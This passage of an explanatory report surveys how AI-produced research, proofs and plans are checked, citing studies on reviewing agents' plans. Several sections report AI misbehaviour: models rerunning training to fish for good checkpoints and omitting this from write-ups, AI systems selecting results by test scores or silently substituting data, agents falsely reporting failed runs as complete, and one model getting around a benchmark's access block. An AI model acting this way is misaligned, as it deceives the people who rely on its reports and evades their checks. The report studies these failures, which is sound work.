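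The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. No kernel could have found this fault, because citations don't affect whether a proof is valid. Douglas and colleagues saw both problems as reasons to hold such material back for a short, fixed period, so that it can appear with an account of what it establishes. But they did not think a committee should set such a policy for itself, so until physicists have discussed the matter openly, the committee will release what it receives without delay and mark it as unassessed.

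Other mathematicians object that correctness was never the main goal. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is only a tool for reaching conceptual understanding and a proxy for measuring it. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes their reasoning. The solution to a famous problem has usually brought a new idea, which others then simplify over the years until students can learn it. If companies treat the number of solved problems as a target, they may produce verdicts of "true" and "false" faster than anyone can extract ideas from them.

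Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), that the standard of understanding has always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. Both sides agree that someone has to interpret a proof after the kernel has checked it, but they disagree on whether people will keep up, which depends on how fast new results arrive and how readable the proofs are.

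In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but considers believing them basically an appeal to authority. Friedman would claim to know that a theorem is true only after studying the proof. By that standard, mathematicians do not know most of the published results they use either, since none of them can check every paper. Lean gives them a more reliable authority on validity, but they still have to read the proof to learn why the theorem holds.

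STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors submitting to its 2027 edition to show that they understand their work by explaining it on video. Unlike a formal proof, a video can reveal that an author cannot follow the paper's argument. But it is much weaker evidence of the argument's correctness than a formal proof is, because a person can explain a false proof fluently.

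## Faults that remain when every claim in a paper passes

A proof checker tests both claims and the inferences between them, but checks on citations, code and data test only the claims. An empirical paper can therefore pass all of these checks and still mislead readers or be of no use to them.

Suppose that a (fictional) paper reports on a computer program that teaches fractions to ten-year-olds. Every finding in it is correct, but it could still have any of four faults:

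| Fault | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion goes beyond the findings. | Children who used the program more got better marks, and the paper concludes that the program caused the improvement. | An experiment that assigns children to the program at random |
| The authors picked the result from many. | They tried 20 versions of the program and report only the one with the best marks. | A log of every version they tried |
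| The paper leaves out contrary results. | Children who spent the same time on worksheets improved just as much, but the paper does not mention them. | The original plan of the study, or its complete results |
| The question or method was not worth pursuing. | Larger studies had already answered the question. | Knowledge of earlier research |

A list of the paper's claims would include its conclusion about the program. But no table or log contains that conclusion, so a judge has to decide whether the findings together justify it.

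### Conclusions that go beyond the findings

A synthesis statement interprets several findings together and reports no single finding or source. An evaluation of Kosmos, an AI research system from the company Edison Scientific, suggests that AI systems get these statements wrong more often than others. Kosmos spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and searching the literature, then writes reports in which every statement cites either a publication or the code behind it. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to label each one "supported" or "refuted". The paper gives only percentages, but just one set of whole numbers fits them:

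| Type of statement | Supported | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Because there were only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate for such statements could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. The three reports may also be unusual. Mitchener and colleagues call them representative but do not say how they chose them.

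The scientists labelled a statement "supported" if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, and "refuted" if their analysis or search gave a different result. They did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they judged whether a statement was right, not whether Kosmos had good grounds for it. A lucky guess would pass if another paper supported it, and a reasonable finding could fail if the scientist analysed the data differently. The scientists also had no label for "uncertain", which is often the fairest verdict on an interpretation.

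In one report, Kosmos drew an overconfident conclusion from accurate findings. It received measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice that researchers had cooled by activating certain neurons. It found that nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had increased and their precursors had decreased. Its figures for the 15 chemicals that changed most were almost identical to those from the original human analysis. Kosmos concluded that the brain was recycling old material into nucleotides. It ruled out the alternative, that the brain was making more of them from scratch, because nucleotide levels did not rise and fall with those of the raw materials.

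But the measurements came from a single moment, 30 minutes after the neurons were activated, and researchers cannot tell from the amount of a chemical how fast cells are making it or using it up. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion about new nucleotides is not definitive. A judge could confirm every measurement and every correlation without noticing the problem. Researchers would have to track the chemicals over time to settle the question.

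### Testing Kosmos's hypotheses against random genes

A correlation can also be correct and mean very little. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, examined three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed in radiation biology. They rebuilt each analysis and repeated it thousands of times with randomly chosen genes in place of the ones Kosmos had named. If random genes predict the outcome just as well, the original result gives no reason to think Kosmos's genes are special.

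| Hypothesis | Result with Kosmos's genes | Random choices that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA damage genes predict how strongly cells respond to radiation. | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% | False |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses certain genes in breast cancer cells. | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates certain other genes in those cells. | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
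| Twelve genes predict how soon prostate cancer returns after treatment. | 61.3% of pairs of patients in the right order (guessing gives 50%) | 1.66% | Uncertain |

Nusrat and Nusrat called the prostate cancer result uncertain because it did not stand out on a second measure. The risk of the cancer returning rose with the 12-gene score, but the relationship was at least as strong for 37% of random gene sets.

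Two of the other verdicts are probably too firm. The data for the five DNA damage genes came from only four cell lines. Two unrelated rankings of four items have a correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction 75% of the time, and a perfect correlation one time in 12. Four cell lines could therefore neither establish nor refute the hypothesis, and "untested" would be a better label than "false".

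The significance of the CDO1 result depends on how Kosmos found the gene. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes had a correlation at least as strong as CDO1's. If Kosmos picked CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for strong correlations, finding one would not be surprising, because dozens would have qualified. Nusrat and Nusrat could not rule this out because they used the same 16 cell lines as Kosmos, but a test on new cell lines could.

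### Results chosen from many runs

Choosing the best of many results can make a useless method look good. Suppose a new way of training a model makes no difference to accuracy on average, but accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A researcher who runs it 20 times and reports only the best run will, on average, report an improvement of about 1.9 points. The best run did produce the reported result, so FabScore's check against the code would verify it.

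Two AI models did something similar in an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Each model could use 3,000 GPU hours. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

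Both models repeated almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to raise their scores. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described in detail techniques that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had used.

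Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which removed much of the benefit of having AI do the work. The experiment involved only one research problem, so it does not show how often models behave this way.

Some AI research systems also choose results badly as part of their normal procedure. Machine learning researchers use validation data to choose between versions of a model and keep separate test data for one final measurement. If they choose the version with the best test score, that score will tend to be too high. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* reports an experiment on whether two systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, make this mistake.

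For each of 20 research projects, Luo and colleagues took five versions whose ranking was the same on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same versions. Neither did:

| Version the system chose | Agent Laboratory | AI Scientist v2 |
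|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best in training and validation, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst in training and validation, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

The choice of datasets can distort results in the same way. Luo and colleagues gave AI Scientist v2 a list of 20 datasets at five unlabelled levels of difficulty and asked it to pick four. When the list included the best earlier score on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones, 47.1% of its choices were from the easiest level. Without those scores, the figure was 18.0%. A paper based on the easy datasets could report every score correctly and still make its method look better than it is.

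Logs and code helped Luo and colleagues' AI auditor detect selection by test scores, as well as the other faults they studied. The auditor caught 67% of the cases of selection by test scores with logs and code and 32% without them, while wrongly flagging a similar share of other projects (27% and 25%). It was still far from reliable, but it was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

Newer models find errors much more reliably. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI checkers on papers that evaluate public policies. The best checkers found around 30% of the errors in early 2025, and one found 99% in July 2026. However, the test covers only the kinds of error in its own classification, and the 99% comes from cases with a single error. Even a perfect checker could not find a discarded run that nobody had recorded.

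An agent's own summary can't replace that record. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study of 849 failed runs by ten models using the coding tool Claude Code. In 641 of them (75.5%), the final message said the work was complete.

### Results that the paper leaves out

Luo and colleagues also found that AI-written papers can omit facts that would change how a reader interprets a result. They gave AI Scientist v2 data with 20% or 30% of the answers deliberately made wrong, so even a perfect method should have scored only about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, the system reported scores between 97% and 100%. The code and logs showed that it had sometimes used only part of the data or invented its own, which the papers did not always disclose.

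As Zhang's tests showed, a judge can catch omissions by looking in an answer for each part of a complete reference answer. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, did this with SciConBench, a test based on more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews. In each review, experts gather the studies on a medical question, assess their quality and write a short conclusion. An AI system answers the same question by searching the web, and its answer receives a score for completeness:

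recall = (expert facts that the answer supports) ÷ (all expert facts)

For example, suppose the experts conclude that a drug reduces pain, that the reduction is small, that more patients feel sick and that the evidence is weak. An AI system answers only that the drug reduces pain. Everything in the answer is correct, but it includes only one of the experts' four conclusions, so its recall is 25%.

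In the main test, eight systems missed between 55.4% and 84.7% of the expert facts. Newer models did somewhat better, but none covered more than 49% of the facts when they could not look up the review. OpenEvidence, a medical AI service that many US doctors use, could look it up but covered only 51.7%.

Jung and colleagues read 20 logs to find out what had gone wrong. Eighteen contained errors in combining the evidence, such as treating "very uncertain" evidence as more certain than it was or inventing an effect size. Only six contained errors in finding or choosing sources. This fits Kosmos's low score on synthesis statements, although 20 logs are a small sample.

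Preparing a reference answer can take a lot of work, since a Cochrane review may draw on hundreds of publications. The researchers also have to hide the answer from the AI system. When they blocked access to the reviews and to pages that might reveal their conclusions, every system's F1 fell by between 0.020 and 0.172. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the block by using a review's identification number from memory to request the text from a database. The researchers then blocked that method too.

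Hiding the web page does not help if a model memorized the review in training, so the main test used only 268 reviews, all newer than the training data of the models it compared. According to the project's website, Princeton University's *SciConBench*, the team adds new reviews every month so that it can keep testing new models fairly.

Measuring recall also requires someone to decide whether an answer contains a given fact. Two doctors agreed on this in 83% of cases and needed about six minutes per fact. The language model that took over the task agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. But leaving out a dangerous side effect still lowers recall no more than leaving out a minor detail.

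For a paper with new results, the closest substitute for a reference answer is a complete list of the experiments the authors planned and ran. A judge can compare the list with the paper and ask what happened to anything missing. This exposes results the authors left out, but not an important control experiment they never thought of.

### Questions and methods that were not worth pursuing

A paper may be accurate, complete and modest in its conclusions but still not be worth reading. Conferences try to filter out such papers through peer review, but acceptance is weak evidence that an AI system does good research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can generate many papers cheaply, submit them all and mention only those that get in. Reviewers also disagree. When two NeurIPS committees assessed the same papers,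 they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore used reviewers who knew the question unusually well. They gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days to work and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a conference. The Personas paper was about controlling a language model's personality traits. The TabPFN paper was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables has changed in ways that could make its predictions unreliable.

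The agents' individual results seem to have been sound. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result, and the researchers found no sign in the logs of hidden or misrepresented experiments. Subordinate agents invented or misreported a result five times, but the main agent caught the problem each time before the final draft. In the Personas project, a fair comparison with a rival method overturned the main claim. If the agent had left that comparison out, the remaining results would still have matched the code.

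Both reviewers nevertheless rejected the papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the agent had settled on its results after the fact. The five main traits seemed hand-picked, the training data was small and poorly justified, and one measure may have been circular. The approach's importance was also unclear, because it did no better than an existing alternative in a fair comparison. Africa found the writing so dense and cautious that it often hid what the agent had done.

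Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected most strongly to its conclusion. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would help. Nguyen called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general rule from a few examples. The paper also added little to earlier work and buried its main points in irrelevant technical detail.

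Only some of these criticisms are about claims that could be false. Measurements of hand-picked traits are still real, and an experiment on too little data can be reproducible. The logs do show how the agents came to make poor choices. The Personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but stopped after five hours because the first one looked promising. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had 110 hours left.

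AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems. The agents' built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it listed the serious problems alongside many minor ones. The agents gave both about equal weight and mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications. These changes make each claim more likely to pass a check without making the paper more useful, so rewarding an agent for the share of its claims that pass would give it a reason to make them.

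It is unclear how good the AI reviewers' judgement was, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested the same tool, also concludes that it "cannot be trusted in isolation".

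The human verdicts have limits too. There were only two papers, and both reviewers knew that an AI agent had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach. Some of the study's leaders had already argued that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to come soon, and they disclose this as a possible bias. However, a second attempt at the TabPFN question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools, had many of the same problems. The reviewers did find the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own, and they thought a few minor findings were interesting.

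Other experts have been more positive about AI research. Seven academic groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that the findings from a full run would have taken them about six months on average. But they were collaborators on the project, and they estimated how long the work would take rather than whether it deserved publication.

A larger study also suggests that a paper can avoid misconduct and serious errors and still be inadequate. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity problems in 114. None of the 135, including the 21 in which they found no such problems, met all the criteria that scientists had set.

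Some weaknesses become visible only when many papers are compared. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites evidence that AI agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do. Each paper might be worth publishing on its own, but a field that relied on such agents could neglect important questions. An expert could notice this by comparing research plans before anyone carries them out.

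## Checking a plan step by step

Unlike the claims in a paper, which a judge can check in any order, each step of a plan changes the conditions for the steps after it. Planning researchers therefore describe a step by its preconditions, which must be true before anyone can carry it out, and its effects, which are what it makes true or false.

Consider a plan for a dinner at home. The cook has to buy a chicken, roast it, bake a pie, lay a tablecloth and put out the plates. One step can affect another in several ways:

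- It can supply what another step needs. The cook can't roast a chicken before buying one.
- It can destroy what another step needs. A tablecloth needs a clear table, so the cook can't lay it after putting out the plates.
- It can alter what another step needs. If the cook puts the chicken in the freezer, it will need longer in the oven.

Dyer's *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, written for a course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, includes a four-step plan for setting a table: lay the tablecloth, put out the glasses, put out the plates, and put out the silverware. The table is clear at the start, so a judge who considers each step alone will find all four possible. But of the 24 possible orders, only the six that begin with the tablecloth work.

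### The Sussman anomaly

Checking larger pieces does not solve the problem. The Sussman anomaly, a well-known puzzle from the 1970s, shows this with three blocks. Block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. It can go on the table or on another block with nothing on top.

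Suppose a planner splits the goal in two and writes a sub-plan for each half:

- To get A onto B, move C to the table, then move A onto B.
- To get B onto C, move B onto C.

From the starting position, each sub-plan achieves its own goal. Joining them fails in either order:

| Order | What happens |
|---|---|
| A onto B, then B onto C | C goes to the table and A goes onto B. B now can't move, because A is on top of it. |
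| B onto C, then A onto B | B goes onto C, which is still on A. C now can't move, because B is on top of it, so A stays trapped at the bottom. |

The plan that works uses the same three moves, but interleaves the sub-plans:

1. Move C to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

This is the only one of the six possible orders of these moves that works. A judge could correctly approve both sub-plans and still not know whether they fit together. Bundy warns in the lecture slides *Partial Order Planning* that a planner can't plan for each goal and then "slap the plans together". The planner could fix the first joined plan by taking A off B again, but the whole plan would then take five moves instead of three.

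### Three tests for a fact in a plan

To check a plan properly, a judge has to ask whether each step's preconditions will hold when its turn comes. Kambhampati and Nau (1996), in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, give three tests for whether a fact holds at a given point in a plan whose order is fixed:

1. Establishment: the fact was true at the start, or an earlier step made it true.
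2. Nondeletion: no step since then has made it false.
3. Executability: every earlier step was possible.

A step is possible if its preconditions hold, so the third test amounts to applying the first two to the preconditions of every earlier step. The whole check is then:

plan works = (every precondition passes tests 1 and 2 just before its step) and (every part of the goal passes tests 1 and 2 at the end)

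The interleaved plan for the blocks passes:

| Point in the plan | Fact needed | What established it |
|---|---|---|
| Before C moves to the table | Nothing is on C | The starting position |
| Before B moves onto C | Nothing is on B or C | The starting position |
| Before A moves onto B | Nothing is on A | Moving C to the table |
| Before A moves onto B | Nothing is on B | The starting position |
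| At the end | B is on C | Moving B onto C |
| At the end | A is on B | Moving A onto B |

No step in between makes any of these facts false. But in the first joined plan, B starts with nothing on it, and moving A onto B changes that before B has to move, so the fact fails the nondeletion test. Dyer calls a step that undoes a needed fact a threat, and repairs the plan by shifting it to before the fact is established or after the fact is needed. Here, shifting "move A onto B" to the end produces the plan that works.

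The tests also expose gaps that a human reader fills in without noticing. The hand that moves Dyer's blocks must be empty before it can pick anything up. At one point the notes summarize the solution in four steps: unstack C from A, pick up B, stack B on C, and stack A on B. Taken literally, this plan fails at the second step because the hand is still holding C. The full version in the same notes has six steps, including putting down C and picking up A.

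A program can apply the tests, which cover both the steps and the links between them. In this respect, the tests resemble the kernel that checks a formal proof. If the step descriptions are right and every test passes, the plan works.

### When the plan leaves the order open

Many plans leave the order of some steps open, for example so that several people can work at once. A judge can check whether such a plan works in every order it allows, or in at least one. Kambhampati and Nau showed that the second check is much harder.

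If a plan passes two tests in every order, then it passes each of them in every order, and the reverse is also true:

every order (P and Q) = every order (P) and every order (Q)

The judge can therefore take one precondition at a time, confirm that it holds in every order, and never return to it. Instead of listing the orders, the judge works out which steps might come between when a fact becomes true and when a step needs it. For a plan with *n* steps, each of these checks takes time proportional to at most *n*³. The number of preconditions grows roughly in line with the number of steps, so the whole check takes time proportional to at most about *n*⁴, which computer scientists call polynomial time. Doubling the length of the plan multiplies that limit by 16, which is manageable for a computer.

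The same shortcut fails for the other question:

some order (P and Q) ≠ some order (P) and some order (Q)

Kambhampati and Nau illustrate this with a plan of two steps in no fixed order. One step puts block A on block B, and the other takes A off B and puts it on the table. A starts on the table, and the question is whether it could end up on B.

| Test | Orders that pass |
|---|---|
| The step that puts A on B is possible | Either |
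| The step that takes A off B is possible | Only if putting A on B comes first |
| Putting A on B is the last thing that happens to A | Only if putting A on B comes last |

No single order passes all the tests, so the right answer is no. A judge who checked each test separately would wrongly answer yes, because each one passes in some order.

The judge has to find a single order of the steps that passes every check, and there may be far too many orders to try. Ten steps with no restrictions have about 3.6 million orders, and 20 have more than two quintillion. Kambhampati and Nau proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve every problem in a large class for which nobody knows such a method.

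The proof turns a logic puzzle into a plan. For each statement in the puzzle that could be true or false, the plan has one step that makes it true and another that makes it false. The later of the two determines whether the statement ends up true, so choosing an order for these steps means choosing an answer to the puzzle. Further steps then record whether that answer breaks any of the puzzle's rules. The plan can end with no recorded violation only if the puzzle has a solution, so a method that could always decide quickly whether the plan can end that way could also decide quickly whether the puzzle has a solution.

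In practice, a judge can avoid this difficulty by asking for one specific order of steps. Finding an order that works may be very hard, but running the three tests on a given order is easy. If the plan works only in some order it doesn't state, whoever carries it out has to find that order.

Even for the easier question, a correct test has to allow one step to restore a fact that another has undone. Suppose two drivers each open a gate, drive through and close it, in any overlapping order, and the gate must be shut at the end. Either driver might close it last, but the final action is always a closing, so the gate ends up shut. A judge that required a single step to make the fact true for good would wrongly reject this plan. Kambhampati and Nau give an abstract plan with the same structure.

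The easier question also becomes hard when a step's effect depends on the situation. For example, pressing a light switch turns the light on if it was off, and off if it was on. With ordinary steps, the judge can reject a plan if one precondition fails in one order. But a person can always press a switch, so that step never fails, and the judge has to trace what the switch does in each order. Kambhampati and Nau explain that no known method can check every order of such a plan in polynomial time.

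### What the tests assume

All these tests apply to descriptions of the steps, so they are only as good as the descriptions. Suppose the cook's plan for dinner is to buy a chicken, roast it from five o'clock, put the pie in the oven at six, lay the cloth, put out the plates and serve at seven. It could pass all three tests on paper and still fail:

| Assumption | How the dinner could fail |
|---|---|
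| The list of effects is complete. | The chicken fills the oven until seven, so there is no room for the pie at six. The description of roasting did not mention this. |
| The effects are certain. | The cook goes to the shop, but it has sold out of chickens. |
| The judge knows the starting state. | The oven broke last week, and nobody told the cook. |
| The goal captures what people want. | Dinner is on the table at seven, but the guest is a vegetarian. |

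Adding detail can fix any one of these. The cook could list "the oven is full" as an effect of roasting, and the nondeletion test would then catch the clash with the pie. But someone has to think of the detail first, and the tests don't show that it is missing.

Software developers describe similar failures in plans written by coding agents. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners about how they review such plans. One had seen a plan made impossible by a network restriction recorded only deep in another team's documentation. Another said some constraints existed only "in someone's head". Both are cases of an unknown starting state, and an agent that searched all the code would still have missed the constraints in the second.

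A plan can also get the goal wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes a developer who imagined asking for a program that plans a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent might write in a fixed stop at T, and the program would do exactly what the plan described, but the developer wanted a setting for how long the break should last.

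### The Plan-Then-Execute study

These assumptions would matter less if people could spot the problems by reading the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks. An AI assistant built on GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a plan for each task, then carried it out one step at a time in a simulation. The researchers chose three tasks with good plans and three with flawed ones.

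One of the four groups of participants had to accept both the plan and the assistant's actions. Another could edit the plan, a third could approve or correct each action, and the fourth could do both. The table shows how often each group ended with a correct result.

| Task | Quality of the assistant's plan (1–5) | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
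| Exchange currency | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages did not differ significantly, but involvement changed the results of some tasks. For the currency exchange, the plan put two transactions into one step. The assistant turned each step into a single action, so it always left one transaction out. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, and a tutorial had explained the rule, but only about one in nine of them got the right result. A person reading the plan as ordinary prose would see nothing missing, because it mentioned both transactions.

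Editing tended to make good plans worse. All three good plans had lower average quality after participants edited them, and for the alarms this significantly reduced the share of correct results.

For the trip to Japan, the plan was good, but when carrying it out, the assistant often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Checking the plan could not have caught this mistake. Correcting the assistant's actions raised the success rate from about 5% to about 22%, but most participants who could have intervened still missed the mistake or failed to fix it.

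He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit plans, an average of about 87% of participants trusted the flawed plans, and about the same share trusted the good ones. The researchers suggest that the plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

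Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes justified, though. The plan for the credit card debt had a quality of only 3, but it led to the right result 78% of the time without any help. Out of 717 cases in which the plan had the top rating, 235 ended in a wrong result, nearly always because the assistant filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. A plan's quality therefore does not reliably predict the result when a fallible agent carries it out.

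Participants who edited plans reported more mental effort and frustration, and were less confident in the plans, than those with no involvement. Participants could not change the plan once the assistant had started executing it, which probably made involvement in execution less useful.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is now a very old model, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well current assistants perform. Participants also risked none of their own money and stood to gain only a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. The finding about trust may still hold for newer models, since their plans look at least as convincing.

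### Choosing between plans

People also struggle to recognize a helpful plan when they are about to use it themselves. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. For each question, participants saw two AI-written plans, chose the one they thought would help more, and then received one of the two at random. The researchers used the resulting 4,388 attempts to estimate which plan in each pair led to faster and more accurate answers, after adjusting for differences in skill.

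The more popular plan was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o, as a judge, did slightly better, at 58.7% and 56.3%. Participants did about equally well with the plan they had chosen and the one they had rejected, so personal taste does not explain the result. But the researchers had already checked the quality of the plans by hand, so the result is weak evidence of whether people can spot a fatal flaw.

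Some of the differences appeared only when people used the plans. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, in one plan users were to look for his "major films", and in the other for the "biggest box office hit". Most people preferred the second plan, but searching for that phrase led five of them to the wrong page. Accuracy was 67% with that plan and 100% with the other. Both steps look reasonable, and a judge could hardly have predicted what the search engine would return.

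Balepur and colleagues then examined 100 failed attempts by people and an AI agent, all using plans that had proved especially unhelpful. Most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly, so checking whether each step is correct would have missed them. A judge would also have to estimate how likely the person or agent is to carry out each step correctly, which is hard to do without watching someone try.

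### Developers who approve agents' plans

Coding agents have made approving plans part of many developers' work. Tools such as Claude Code and Codex have a "plan mode", in which the agent studies the software and proposes changes before making any. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners about how they review these plans. Six skimmed them, limited the time they spent on them or let them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said they had learned from repeated confirmation requests to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

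This is partly sensible, because many developers expect to inspect the code later and can undo a bad change. But when Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in 2025, they found that some also took a good plan as a sign of good code, because they assumed the agent had followed it. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so the habit may be more or less common elsewhere.

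It is unsafe to assume that an agent will follow its plan. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models and eight variations of its plan. The agent sometimes departed from the plan, and regular reminders of the plan made this less common and helped it solve more problems. A standard plan also improved results, but a poor one made them worse than having no plan, so approving a poor plan can do more harm than letting the agent work without one.

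Felder and colleagues built a tool, WAYPOINT, to make plans easier to review. It requires the agent to list its assumptions and mark whether each rests on something it saw in the code, on an outside source, on a check it will run later, or on nothing. The agent must also state which sources it could not reach and give a test for each stage of the work. A reviewer can comment on any part, reject an assumption or add a test. Listing assumptions addresses the problem of the unknown starting state, although an agent can list only the assumptions it recognizes.

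Sixteen people with experience in software engineering used WAYPOINT for one task and an ordinary plan mode for another. They spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising the plan with WAYPOINT, compared with 8.2 minutes in the ordinary mode. With WAYPOINT, they asked for tests or evidence 20 times, compared with 6, and corrected or added to the software's requirements 15 times, compared with 7. They also trusted WAYPOINT more and were more willing to let the agent proceed (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38).

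But their scores on a short quiz about the software and the plan did not improve significantly. With only three questions and 16 participants, the quiz could easily miss a modest improvement, and the researchers did not plant any faults in the plans for participants to find. The study shows that WAYPOINT made people more active and more confident, but not that it made them better at telling good plans from bad ones.

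Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they can find defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on finished work in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed it, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

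Felder and colleagues also had agents carry out all 32 approved plans without supervision. They traced 51 checkable requests that participants had added to the plans. Agents fulfilled 31 of 33 with WAYPOINT and 11 of 18 with the ordinary mode. The requests differed between the two, so the rates are not directly comparable. In one ordinary plan, a participant had asked the agent to compare the finished software with every requirement. The agent copied this into the plan but never did it.

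The researchers' tests caught none of these lapses. All 32 implementations passed, as did 16 that agents had produced without a plan. One passing implementation changed the server software but left out the planned changes to the website and the mobile app. The tests did not cover those parts, but comparing the implementation with the approved plan exposed the omission.

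## Judging a research plan before it is carried out

Nobody can fully describe the effects of a step in a research plan in advance, because the purpose of the research is to discover them. A judge can check that a plan has the team obtain its data before training a model, but not that the training will work. Researchers who study AI-written research plans have therefore mostly scored them with rubrics that list what a good plan for a given question should contain.

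### Making a rubric from a published paper

Writing a rubric for a research question normally takes an expert in the field. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had language models extract rubrics from published papers instead. They wanted to train a model to write better plans without running any experiments. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model reads a paper, picks out up to three insights, and describes the problem that the authors faced before they had each one.
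2. For each problem, the model lists 15 features that any valid plan must have. It should leave out trivial details and numerical results that nobody could have predicted.
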